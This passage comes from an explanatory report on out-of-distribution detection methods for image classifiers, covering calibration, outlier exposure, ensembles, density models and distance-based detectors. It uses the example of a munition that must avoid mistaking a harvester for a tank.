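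The result holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have identical rows in V, which would make their logits change at the same rate. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition. Changing the temperature doesn't help, because the gaps still grow without limit after division by any fixed T. Energy may not help either, because if the winning logit keeps growing, the energy falls without limit and the detector treats the input as extremely familiar.

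The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly apply to images, which have a maximum pixel value. They still tested the construction on image classifiers by scaling up random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For their CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was 8.1. When they clipped the pixel values to the permitted range, networks trained in the ordinary way still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

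Unlike overexposed noise, a harvester in a field has ordinary pixel values, and multiplying the pixel values of a tank image does not produce an image of a harvester. The theorem shows that high confidence cannot guarantee that an object is familiar, but it doesn't predict how confident the munition's classifier will be about any particular new object. In the same experiments, the CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% confidence on its own test images, 80% on house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other classes. A threshold can therefore separate some unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but not all, because the individual scores overlap.

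### Calibration and what happens to it in the snow

Some of this may look like poor calibration, meaning that the classifier's stated confidence does not match its accuracy. If a well-calibrated classifier labels 1,000 vehicles with 90% confidence each, about 900 of the labels are correct. Researchers often measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

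A common way to calibrate a classifier's confidence is to divide the logits by a temperature T, as ODIN does. ODIN uses the temperature to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. For calibration, developers instead choose the T that best matches confidence to accuracy on familiar images held out of training.

That value of T fits the conditions shown in the calibration images. Suppose the munition's developers calibrate the classifier on summer photographs, and 90% of its answers at 90% confidence are right. In snow, perhaps only 60% of such answers are right. The software still divides the logits by the same T, so the stated confidence will be accurate in snow only if the logits happen to shrink by the right amount.

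Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how much calibration deteriorates under covariate shift. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger collection with a thousand classes, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table gives the expected calibration error across these 80 distorted versions, in percentage points.

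| Position among the distorted versions | CIFAR-10, uncorrected | CIFAR-10, temperature correction | ImageNet, uncorrected | ImageNet, temperature correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 5.7 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| 75th percentile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 12.9 |

The temperature correction still helped on distorted images, but on a quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 versions, confidence and accuracy remained about 18 points or more apart. Averaging ten separately trained networks reduced that figure to 11.0 points. On advertising data in which the researchers randomly replaced some of the entries, the temperature correction raised the median error from 9.7 to 11.3 points.

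The image networks in this study were fairly small and are now seven years old, so the table does not show how large the gap would be in a current military classifier. But the reason for the gap still applies, because a temperature chosen on summer images contains no information about how often the classifier will be wrong in snow.

Calibration on the known classes helps even less with the harvester. None of the ten labels is right, so the confidence in each should be zero, but softmax can't assign zero to all of them. Ovadia and colleagues also tested inputs from entirely new classes by giving images of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. Most of the methods gave high-confidence answers.

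### Training with sample outliers

Developers can also train a classifier on examples from outside the known classes, which ordinary training ignores. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) continued training a trained classifier on both familiar images and outliers. They kept the usual penalty for familiar images. For outliers, which in the CIFAR experiments came from a huge collection of web images, they added a penalty that grows as the classifier's probabilities move away from an equal split. With ten classes, the classifier learns to give an outlier a probability of about 10% for each class. They found that adding an eleventh class for "anything else" instead did not detect outliers as well.

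With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs, the average false alarm rate on the CIFAR-10 network fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. In a test where half the inputs were unfamiliar and every answer to them counted as wrong, a measure of calibration error also fell, from 19.4% to 9.3%.

Liu and colleagues built a similar method that penalizes familiar images whose energy is too high and outliers whose energy is too low. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, the method missed 3.3% of unfamiliar images while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar ones. The softmax version of outlier exposure missed 8.5% at the same false-alarm rate.

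None of the test collections supplied the outliers for training, so the networks had learned something that carried over to new material. A network for house numbers, for example, became better at flagging emojis after training with photographs of natural scenes. But how much carries over depends heavily on which outliers the developers choose:

- When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to familiar images, the network quickly memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.
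- For a CIFAR-100 network, using the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers hardly helped.
- For a CIFAR-10 network, they measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100% is perfect. Ten outlier classes from CIFAR-100 gave 78.5%, thirty gave 85.1% and fifty gave 85.3%. Variety helped, but only up to a point.

Hein and colleagues got a similarly mixed result when they trained their network to give low confidence on noise images, including ones altered to raise its confidence. Average confidence on images of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images, it stayed at 76%.

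Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network that recognizes 365 kinds of scene with outliers from a collection of about 22,000 classes, and its average false alarm rate fell from 63.5% to 28.2%. The extra training did not help on a test set of 69 other kinds of scene, which the network had not learned. Catching 95% of those images caused false alarms on 87.3% of familiar scenes before the training and 87.5% after it. This result should worry the munition's developers most, because a harvester among military vehicles is also a new class of the same general sort as the familiar ones, and even a very broad set of outliers may not help the network detect it.

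*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) explains this dependence mathematically by proving that the ideal result of energy training with outliers is equivalent to a detector that separates the training images from the chosen outliers. If the outliers are furniture, animals and street scenes, the developers are therefore training the network to tell military vehicles from those things. How the detector classifies a harvester depends on which group it resembles more. Like many military vehicles, a harvester has tracks or large wheels, metal panels and something like a barrel.

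Choosing outliers closer to the targets seems likely to help. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that random natural images were not very informative for a collection of manufactured products, and that the method struggles when the differences are subtle. In the text experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, making the outliers more like the familiar data improved detection significantly, because otherwise the network could rely on superficial cues. When they gave more weight to difficult outliers, the network got better at detecting the hardest cases but slightly worse at detecting plain noise. The munition's developers would probably want aerial photographs of farm and construction machinery in the same fields and light as the tanks, along with a broad mix of other images.

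## Disagreement among several models

The scores described so far all come from one network. Developers can also train several networks on the same images and compare their answers. The networks should agree on the kinds of image that are common in the training set, because each was trained to give the correct answer for them. No training image showed a harvester, so the networks were not trained to give the same answer for one and may well disagree. The munition's detector can raise an alarm when they do.

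In a curve-fitting example from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) fitted five small networks to 20 noisy points along y = x³. Combining the five networks improved the uncertainty estimates, especially far from the points, where many different curves fit the data.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design that developers train separately. The procedure goes like this:

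1. The developers make several copies of one network design, usually five, and give each copy different random starting values for its adjustable numbers.
2. They train each copy on the whole training set, with the images in a different random order.
3. In use, every copy computes its own class probabilities for the new image.
4. The software averages these probabilities to get the ensemble's answer, and computes an unfamiliarity score from the average or from the differences between the copies.

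The networks therefore differ only in their random starting values and the random order in which they see the training images. Developers could make them differ more by giving each its own random sample of the images, drawn with replacement. But each network would then see only about 63% of the distinct images, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made the results worse.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few networks. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, and only to 18.7% with ten.

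Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, gets several answers from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's internal units at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on. The software runs the same image through the network perhaps ten times, with different units switched off each time, and compares the answers as if they came from ten networks.

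Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, but its ten versions are small variations on that network and tend to make the same mistakes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and showed them letters. Monte Carlo dropout still gave high-confidence answers for some letters, while the ensemble became less certain much faster as they added members.

Ensembles also did better in a recent comparison. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the small CIFAR-10 photographs and tested whether they could detect images of house numbers as out-of-distribution. The AUROC was 89.3% for a single network, 88.4% for Monte Carlo dropout and 92.4% for a deep ensemble.

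### Ambiguous images and missing training data

A classifier can be unsure for two reasons. If fog hides most of a vehicle, the image may fit a tank and a truck equally well, and more training images would not change that. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. The classifier may also be unsure about a harvester because its training set contained none. This is epistemic uncertainty, which training on harvesters would reduce.

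Heim (2022) explains the difference in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, a presentation for the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the US Department of Defense. One slide shows a classifier that labels a military truck as friendly with 98% confidence. Heim proposes that when confidence is low, a robot could mark the vehicle as unknown or move to get a better view. A better view could help with a vehicle in fog, but not with the harvester, because the munition has no class for it.

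Disagreement between networks offers a way to tell the two apart. It uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a choice between "tank" and "not tank", entropy is 0 bits if the classifier is certain and 1 bit if it gives each answer 50%. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the split as follows:

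disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members

Suppose three networks give probabilities of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05 that an object is a tank. Their average is 0.50, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The three predictions have entropies of 0.29, 1 and 0.29 bits, which average 0.52. The remaining 0.48 bits come from disagreement among the networks.

| Probability of "tank" from each network | Total uncertainty (bits) | Average of the members (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
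|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The second row could represent the vehicle in fog, for which all three networks give similarly uncertain predictions. A detector based on total uncertainty would raise an alarm for the first two rows, while one based on disagreement would do so only for the first. If the third row represents a harvester, neither detector raises an alarm and the munition attacks it as a tank.

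The split is less reliable than the names suggest, because an unfamiliar object can also make each network unsure on its own. Predictions of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 for a harvester produce 0.98 bits of average entropy and only 0.02 bits of disagreement, so the formula attributes nearly all of the uncertainty to an ambiguous image when the actual cause is missing training data.

### Why the networks can be wrong together

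The third row shows the method's main weakness. Although the three networks started from different random weights, they have the same design and learned from the same images, so all three may have learned the same shortcut, such as treating any long tube, including the harvester's unloading pipe, as a gun barrel.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw a simple case of this with the digits and letters. The networks agreed more about "I" than about any other letter, because it looks like the digit 1.

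Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trace such mistakes to the task the network is trained on. A network trained only to separate cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares some of a truck's features. Every member of an ensemble learns the same task, so any of them may make this mistake.

Unlike the distance methods in the next section, an ensemble also does not check whether an image resembles the training images. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that disagreement is useful only if the members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, and that developers have to test whether they do.

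The method may work better for faults in learning. If one network fails to learn a rare type of tank because of its random starting weights, the others may have learned it and will then disagree with the first. But in the traffic-sign example of Hodge and colleagues, the network missed a sign because of the training settings its developers had chosen. Ensemble members normally share those settings, so they could all miss the same sign.

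Li and colleagues also argue that disagreement becomes less useful as the training set grows. With unlimited images of the ten vehicle types, almost no uncertainty would remain about how to separate them, so the disagreement would disappear even though the weapon could still encounter a harvester. They demonstrated this by adding a final layer to an existing network and estimating mathematically how much the layer's adjustable numbers could vary. As they trained the layer on more images of planes, dogs and trucks, it got worse at detecting other things. They did not test separately trained networks, whose random starting points may preserve some of the disagreement.

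Larger networks may also disagree less. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) divided 24 networks into groups, averaged the answers within each group and measured how much the groups disagreed. Larger groups disagreed less and were slightly worse at detecting house numbers. Kirsch suspects that a wide network does similar averaging internally. In a test with networks for handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less but were slightly better at detecting images of clothing.

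If the munition's developers replaced each network with a larger one, they would have to set a new threshold, because even a harvester might no longer cause enough disagreement among the networks to reach the old one.

### Different designs and different sensors

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that mixing network designs to make an ensemble's members less alike gave no extra protection against changes in appearance. They combined networks with different designs but similar accuracy, drawing on 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and tested these ensembles on images of known classes that came from other collections or that software had distorted. The ensembles did no better on these images than would be expected of a single network with the same accuracy on familiar images. The test does not show how the mixed ensembles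 would respond to a new kind of object.

Networks that use different sensors might share fewer mistakes. A harvester and a howitzer with similar outlines could look different in a thermal image. But a network trained on thermal images of the same ten vehicle types could still label the harvester a howitzer. The networks would also disagree about an ordinary tank if smoke blocked only one sensor's view, which would cause false alarms. Abe and colleagues worked only with photographs, so their result doesn't show whether a second sensor would help.

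### Whether an ensemble detects more than one network

Xia and Bouganis tested the idea behind the method on larger photographs. They trained five networks, treated 200 ImageNet classes as familiar, and used nine collections of unfamiliar images. The table shows the average over all nine collections and, separately, the result for the collection whose new classes were most similar to the familiar ones. A lower FPR95 is better.

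| Score | AUROC, all nine | FPR95, all nine | FPR95, similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 86.0% | 62.1% | 82.3% |
| One network, energy | 88.6% | 47.7% | 82.6% |
| Five networks, entropy of the average | 88.2% | 58.0% | 80.9% |
| Five networks, disagreement only | 83.5% | 78.8% | 84.2% |
| Five networks, average energy | 90.2% | 43.4% | 80.5% |

Disagreement was the worst score in the table, even though it needs five networks. Xia and Bouganis explain that the individual networks were often already unsure about unfamiliar images, as in the example with 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, and unsure networks cannot disagree much. Disagreement did best on a collection of images chosen because a trained network was confidently wrong about them. It could therefore supplement the other scores when the networks are confident but give different answers.

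The ensemble still improved the ordinary scores. Xia and Bouganis think this is because each network makes different mistakes as a detector, and averaging the scores cancels some of them out. The munition's developers would do better to average the energy scores of five networks than to measure how much the networks disagree. But averaged over the nine collections, a single network with the energy score beat every ensemble score based on entropy, so the choice of score mattered more than the number of networks.

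The last column is the most relevant to the harvester. Every FPR95 was above 80%, which would make any of these detectors nearly useless at that setting under either meaning of FPR95.

Five networks also have five times as many parameters as one, so the developers could use the same resources for a single larger network. Abe and colleagues compared a group of four small networks with one wider network of similar accuracy. The group and the wider network improved on a single small network for mostly the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on newly collected images of the same classes.

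Abe and colleagues also compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally unsure. The networks disagreed about as much on the familiar images as on the shifted ones, so disagreement added little information about the shift. They concluded that the only reasons to prefer an ensemble to a well-chosen single network were practical, though they noted that such a network isn't always easy to find. All of their shifted images showed known classes, like the tank in snow.

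The newer results don't settle the question for the harvester. Zamyatin and colleagues found that ensembles did better on unfamiliar objects than a single network the size of one member. Li and colleagues report that larger networks trained on more data are generally better at out-of-distribution detection, but learn very slowly to separate known classes from similar new ones. Neither study compared an ensemble with one network of equal total size on new kinds of object.

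### Cost on a small munition

An ensemble needs computation and memory in proportion to its number of networks. Suppose one network takes 30 milliseconds per image and the munition dives at 50 metres per second. The munition travels 1.5 metres while one network runs, 7.5 metres while five run one after another, and 15 metres during ten passes of Monte Carlo dropout. A processor that can run the five networks in parallel reduces the delay but, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* points out, it does not reduce the total computation or storage.

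A delay of a few metres' travel may be acceptable early in a dive, but the same processor may also have to track the target and steer. Developers could reduce the average load by running the extra networks only when the first one has found a permitted target, because an alarm makes no difference for an object that the munition would not attack anyway. The full load would still come just before an attack.

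For devices with little memory, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also suggest training one smaller network to imitate the ensemble. If that network learns only the average prediction, though, its output no longer separates ambiguity from disagreement. The first two rows of the three-network example both average 0.50.

### Substitutes that need a single pass

BatchEnsemble is designed to give the benefit of an ensemble while using few more resources than one network. In each layer, the members share one large table of adjustable numbers, and each member has two short lists of its own that rescale the table's rows and columns. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate networks need 5 million numbers, whereas five BatchEnsemble members need 1.01 million. All the members can run in a single pass.

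Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members of a BatchEnsemble were almost identical. On images of house numbers, the members' disagreement measured 0.010, compared with 0.277 for a real ensemble, and the AUROC of 88.8% was no better than a single network's. Zamyatin and colleagues acknowledge that BatchEnsemble's developers reported stronger results with larger networks and longer training.

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) tests a method that computes a range of plausible probabilities for each class from one trained network, which takes less computation than using several. It scored 0.885 at detecting images of house numbers as out-of-distribution, where higher is better. Of four methods that use five networks, three scored higher, between 0.917 and 0.943, and one scored 0.843. The best of the four reached 0.953 with ten networks.

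An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which can be zero, instead of probabilities. A common version adds 1 to the evidence for each class and divides each result by their total to get the probabilities. It divides the number of classes by the same total to measure how much evidence is missing.

With 9 units of evidence for "tank" and 9 for "not tank", each answer gets a probability of 10/20, or 50%, and the missing-evidence score is 2/20, or 0.1. With no evidence for either, each still gets 50%, but the missing-evidence score is 2/2, or 1. One pass through the network can therefore distinguish an ambiguous image from one the network has learned nothing about, which an ordinary classifier's probabilities cannot do.

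*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) presents a method that combines several evidential predictions inside one network, and compares it with an ensemble of five on CIFAR-10. The new method scored 91.6 at detecting house numbers and the ensemble 84.8. On the more similar CIFAR-100 photographs, both scored about 89. The ensemble was very slightly better at classifying familiar images and at detecting its own mistakes. The new method's designers ran this comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

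As with the energy score, a network trained without out-of-distribution examples does not directly learn to score them as unfamiliar. It could still assign the harvester 198 units of evidence for "tank" and none for "not tank". It would then classify the harvester as a tank with 99.5% confidence and a missing-evidence score of only 0.01.

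## Density models and distance from the training data

A detector can measure directly how closely an image resembles the training images, instead of comparing the answers of several networks. A density model estimates how probable the whole image is. Distance methods compare the values the network computes internally for the image with those it computed for the training images.

### Learning the density of images

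A density model learns p(x), the probability density of the training inputs. For a single measurement, such as vehicle length, developers could use a histogram. If nearly all training vehicles measured between six and eight metres, a twelve-metre vehicle would fall where the histogram is almost empty and raise an alarm.

An image contains far too many measurements for a histogram. The small photographs in CIFAR-10 have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, so developers train a neural network to compute the density instead. Glow, a well-known model from 2018, works like this:

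1. A series of reversible steps turns the image x into 3,072 other numbers, z.
2. The software computes how probable z would be if each of its numbers came from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. It then corrects for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around the image: log p(x) = log p(z) + log |∂z/∂x|.
4. Training adjusts the steps so that this total is as high as possible for the training images.

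The munition would raise an alarm if log p(x), the log density its model assigns to an image x, fell below a threshold. This seems to fix the overconfidence of softmax, because a density must integrate to one over all possible images, so a model that puts most of the probability on tanks and howitzers has little left for everything else.

### Higher density for the wrong images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* by training Glow on CIFAR-10 and then giving it images of house numbers. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by 3,072, so a lower figure means a higher density.

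| Images given to a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Training photographs | 3.386 |
| Held-out photographs of the same classes | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| An image of a single colour | 0.589 |

The model gave images of house numbers a higher density than the photographs it was trained on. The gap between the house numbers and held-out photographs is 1.075 bits for each of the 3,072 values in an image, or about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of house numbers was shifted towards higher density, so a few odd images did not cause the gap.

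The same thing happened with two other kinds of density model, and with a model trained on photographs of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping the training earlier wouldn't help either. But a model trained on house numbers correctly gave the CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density, so developers can't fix the detector by making high density trigger the alarm instead.

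### Why density and familiarity come apart

Nalisnick and colleagues found that images of house numbers have roughly the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. If a crude model treats each colour value as Gaussian, with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 60, new images with the same mean but half the standard deviation stay closer to the peak of the curve. Their log density is higher by an average of (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375 nats (natural-logarithm units) per value, or about 1,150 nats over an image's 3,072 values.

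"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" derives an approximate formula for a simplified version of Glow. Under this formula, images of house numbers get a higher density than the ordinary photographs the model was trained on, whatever the network's parameters are. Making the photographs greyer also raised their density. Haze has a similar effect on a camera image, so a model trained on tanks could give a harvester in haze a higher density than a tank in clear light.

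An input can also have high density without being typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw 1,000 heads in a row would suspect that a different coin was being used. Typical sequences have about 600 heads. Each is less probable than all heads, but there are vastly more of them.

The standard Gaussian behaves the same way in 1,000 dimensions. Its log density at distance r from the origin is a constant minus r²/2, so the density is highest at the origin. The square of each coordinate averages 1, so a random sample's squared distance from the origin is about 1,000 and its distance about 31.6. Almost every sample lies within about two units of that radius, because there is far more space there than near the origin. The log density at that radius is about 500 nats lower than at the origin, where samples practically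 never fall. A detector that raises an alarm only at low density would therefore rank the origin as the least anomalous point.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suspected in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that image models have the same problem. A model trained on photographs of clothing assigned an all-black image the highest density of any image tested, although it never generates one.

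A more practical explanation is that the models assign higher density to simpler images. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, started with random noise and averaged it over larger and larger blocks until a single colour was left. The density rose steadily as the images became simpler. They also measured the size of each image after lossless compression, using formats such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log density was stronger than −0.9. Compressed size alone would therefore have detected unfamiliar images with about the same accuracy as the trained model.

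The munition's density estimate could therefore depend more on the scenery than on the vehicle. For example, a harvester on a bare, evenly lit field makes a simpler image than a tank at the edge of a wood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found the same bias in diffusion models, which are newer models that learn to remove noise from images. Image complexity strongly affects their likelihoods too.

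### Density depends on how the camera records the scene

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model would not solve the problem, because density is probability per unit of volume, and the volume depends on how one represents the data.

Suppose the brightness of a pixel, x, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no brightness is unusual. Many cameras store something closer to the square root of brightness, z = √x, to preserve detail in dark areas. The density of z is 2z. A dark pixel with x = 0.01 now has z = 0.1 and a density of 0.2, and a bright one with x = 0.81 has z = 0.9 and a density of 1.8. The conversion loses no information about the scene, but it makes the dark pixel look nine times rarer than the bright one.

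Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable reversible re-encoding can give each input almost any density. Another can make the density the same everywhere, so neither a test for low density nor a test for typical density can find anything unusual. In one of their examples, a few white pixels in an almost black picture have the same density as the dark pixels, because the dark pixels are spread over a much wider range of shades. A perfect density model would flag only a particular dark grey that nobody looking at the picture would notice.

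They acknowledge that developers rarely choose an encoding that defeats the detector. But the camera, its contrast processing and the software that shrinks the image all change the encoding, and nobody picks them to make low density match what a person would call unusual.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites other work that challenges the typicality explanation and attributes the failures to errors in the models' density estimates. Part of the disagreement is about whether the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. If a harvester could never appear among the training images, its true density is zero under any encoding, and a model that gives it a high density has learned the wrong function. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest random noise in the pixels makes every image possible in principle. Either way, the munition's developers have no perfect model, and they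 can't test a density model on every object missing from its training data.

### Correcting the density

Serrà and colleagues corrected for simplicity by subtracting an image's compressed size from the model's figure, both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Suppose a photograph of a tank needs 3.4 bits per dimension under the trained model and 4.4 under the compressor, which gives a score of −1.0. An image of a harvester on a bare field might need 2.5 bits under the model and 2.2 under the compressor, which gives a score of +0.3. The harvester then ranks as further from the training data than the tank, although the model's bits alone would give the opposite ranking.

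The table shows the AUROC of the plain density and the corrected score for models trained on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++, another density model, predicts the colour values of an image one after another.

| New images | Glow, density | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% | 59.9% | 87.0% |
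| Celebrity faces | 62.1% | 86.3% | 62.4% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |

The correction almost completely fixes the failure on house numbers. It helps much less with the photographs in CIFAR-100, which are more similar to the training images, and with PixelCNN++ detection on them is barely better than guessing. The harvester is probably closer to the CIFAR-100 case.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a second trained model instead of a compressor. They wanted to recognize DNA from unknown bacteria, but the first model's density depended heavily on how often the letters G and C occurred, which does little to identify the species. They therefore trained a background model on the same sequences after randomly replacing some of the letters, typically 10% to 20%, which destroyed the specific patterns but roughly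 kept the general statistics. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's density to the second's, so whatever both models capture equally well cancels out. AUROC rose from 62.6% to 75.5%, which means that about a quarter of the pairs of known and unknown sequences were still in the wrong order.

In the munition's images, the field and the light would be the background. If the two models fit this background equally well, the ratio depends only on the vehicle. The developers would still have to decide how strongly to scramble the images for the second model. Ren and colleagues tuned this on a small set of unfamiliar data or on simulated examples.

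Ratios also avoid the encoding problem, because re-encoding an image changes both densities by the same factor, which then cancels. But as Le Lan and Dinh point out, developers have to choose the background distribution, which amounts to guessing what unfamiliar inputs look like. Using plain density also involves such a guess. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that density is the best possible score if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the input space. For images made of pixels, an even spread means random static, which a munition has little need to distinguish from a tank.

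The 2019 typicality test raises an alarm when an image's log density is too far above or below the average on the training data, so it can flag an image for being too probable. The threshold comes from repeated random draws of held-out familiar images.

Nalisnick and colleagues applied the test to groups of images, each drawn from a single source. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every group of ten. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 groups, even with 150 images in each. A model trained on faces gave CIFAR photographs densities that matched those of the faces so closely that no threshold could have separated them.

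A test that works on groups of images is a problem for the munition because it has to decide about one vehicle. It could collect ten frames of the same harvester during its approach, but they would be nearly identical. The test assumes independent samples, so they would not provide ten times the evidence.

Some later corrections work on a single image. *The Signal in the Noise* describes one called likelihood regret, which briefly trains the model further on the new image and measures how much the image's likelihood improves. The improvement should be small for a familiar image. But the munition would have to train a network in flight for every sighting.

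Other detectors use generative models without computing a density. They add noise to the image or compress it, let the model restore it, and raise an alarm if the result differs too much from the original. A model trained only on military vehicles should restore a harvester poorly, but it may do so well if it has learned to restore metal panels, wheels and tubes in general. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points to a trade-off between detecting near and far OOD inputs, and cites work suggesting that no single method excels at both.

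### Mahalanobis distance

Pixels contain a lot of detail that has nothing to do with vehicles, and a trained classifier ignores much of it. Just before classifying an image, it represents the image as a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called features. The space of all such lists is called the feature space, and images of the same vehicle type are usually close together in it.

The Mahalanobis method fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest one. If z is the new image's feature list, μ_c the average list for class c and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and which of them vary together, the squared distance is:

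d²(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

In a simplified example, two features vary independently among howitzers, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the average howitzer lies at (10, 5). An image at (14, 5) is four units from the average, which is two standard deviations of the first feature, so its Mahalanobis distance is 2. An image at (10, 7) is only two units away, but that is four standard deviations of the second feature, so its distance is 4. With a threshold of 3, the detector would flag only the second image.

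The munition would need to store only ten average lists and one matrix. The method's main weakness is the Gaussian assumption. If tanks form one cluster seen from the front and another seen from the side, their average lies in the gap between the clusters, and the method could rate an object there as a perfect match for a tank.

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, apply feature-based methods to radar images of ten vehicles, including a self-propelled howitzer, several personnel carriers and a bulldozer. They warn that the right threshold depends on which vehicles are unknown, and nobody can list those before a battle. When they trained a network on five of the vehicles, the softmax score made it fairly easy to tell those five from the others. When they swapped the two groups, the boundary became much less clear.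 They expect feature-based methods to be highly sensitive to the choice of unknown vehicles as well.

Their remedy is to use the differences between pairs of feature lists instead of the lists themselves. If two radar images share the same kind of ground clutter, subtraction removes much of it, but not random noise. They report more stable detection across different sets of unknown vehicles.

### Nearest neighbours

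Deep k-nearest neighbours drops the Gaussian assumption and compares the new image with individual training images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, whose radar results came up at the start, uses the method in this form:

1. Run all n training images through the network and store their feature lists.
2. Divide each list by its length, so that every list has length 1.
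3. For each stored list, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the others, and sort these n distances from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the share α of familiar images that may raise an alarm. The threshold is the distance at position n × (1 − α).
5. For a new image, compute its features, divide them by their length and measure the distance to the k-th nearest stored list. Raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

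With 10,000 training images and α = 1%, the threshold is the 9,900th distance. If each list has 256 numbers of four bytes, the collection takes up about 10 megabytes, which is small compared with many image networks.

The choice of k determines how much a single training image can affect the result. If k is 1 and somebody has mislabelled one harvester as a howitzer, every similar harvester will have a close neighbour and pass as familiar. With k = 10, one such mistake is not enough to make them pass.

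Dividing by the length also removes information about how strongly the network responded, because the distance between two lists of length 1 depends only on the angle between them. In the earlier three-class example, the howitzer and the harvester had the same gaps between the classes and differed only in the strength of the response. If the harvester's features pointed in the same direction as a howitzer's but were half as large, the distance after dividing would be zero. An energy score might still detect the difference, so a weapon could reasonably use both.

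### Features that don't help

Distance methods work poorly when only a few features distinguish the new object. Suppose the network has 256 independent, normally distributed features. For familiar images, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 256, with a standard deviation of about 23. A harvester that is ordinary in 255 features and four standard deviations from the mean in the last one has a squared distance of about 271, which is well within the normal range. A test on that one feature would easily detect the harvester, because only about one familiar image in 16,000 is that far from the mean.

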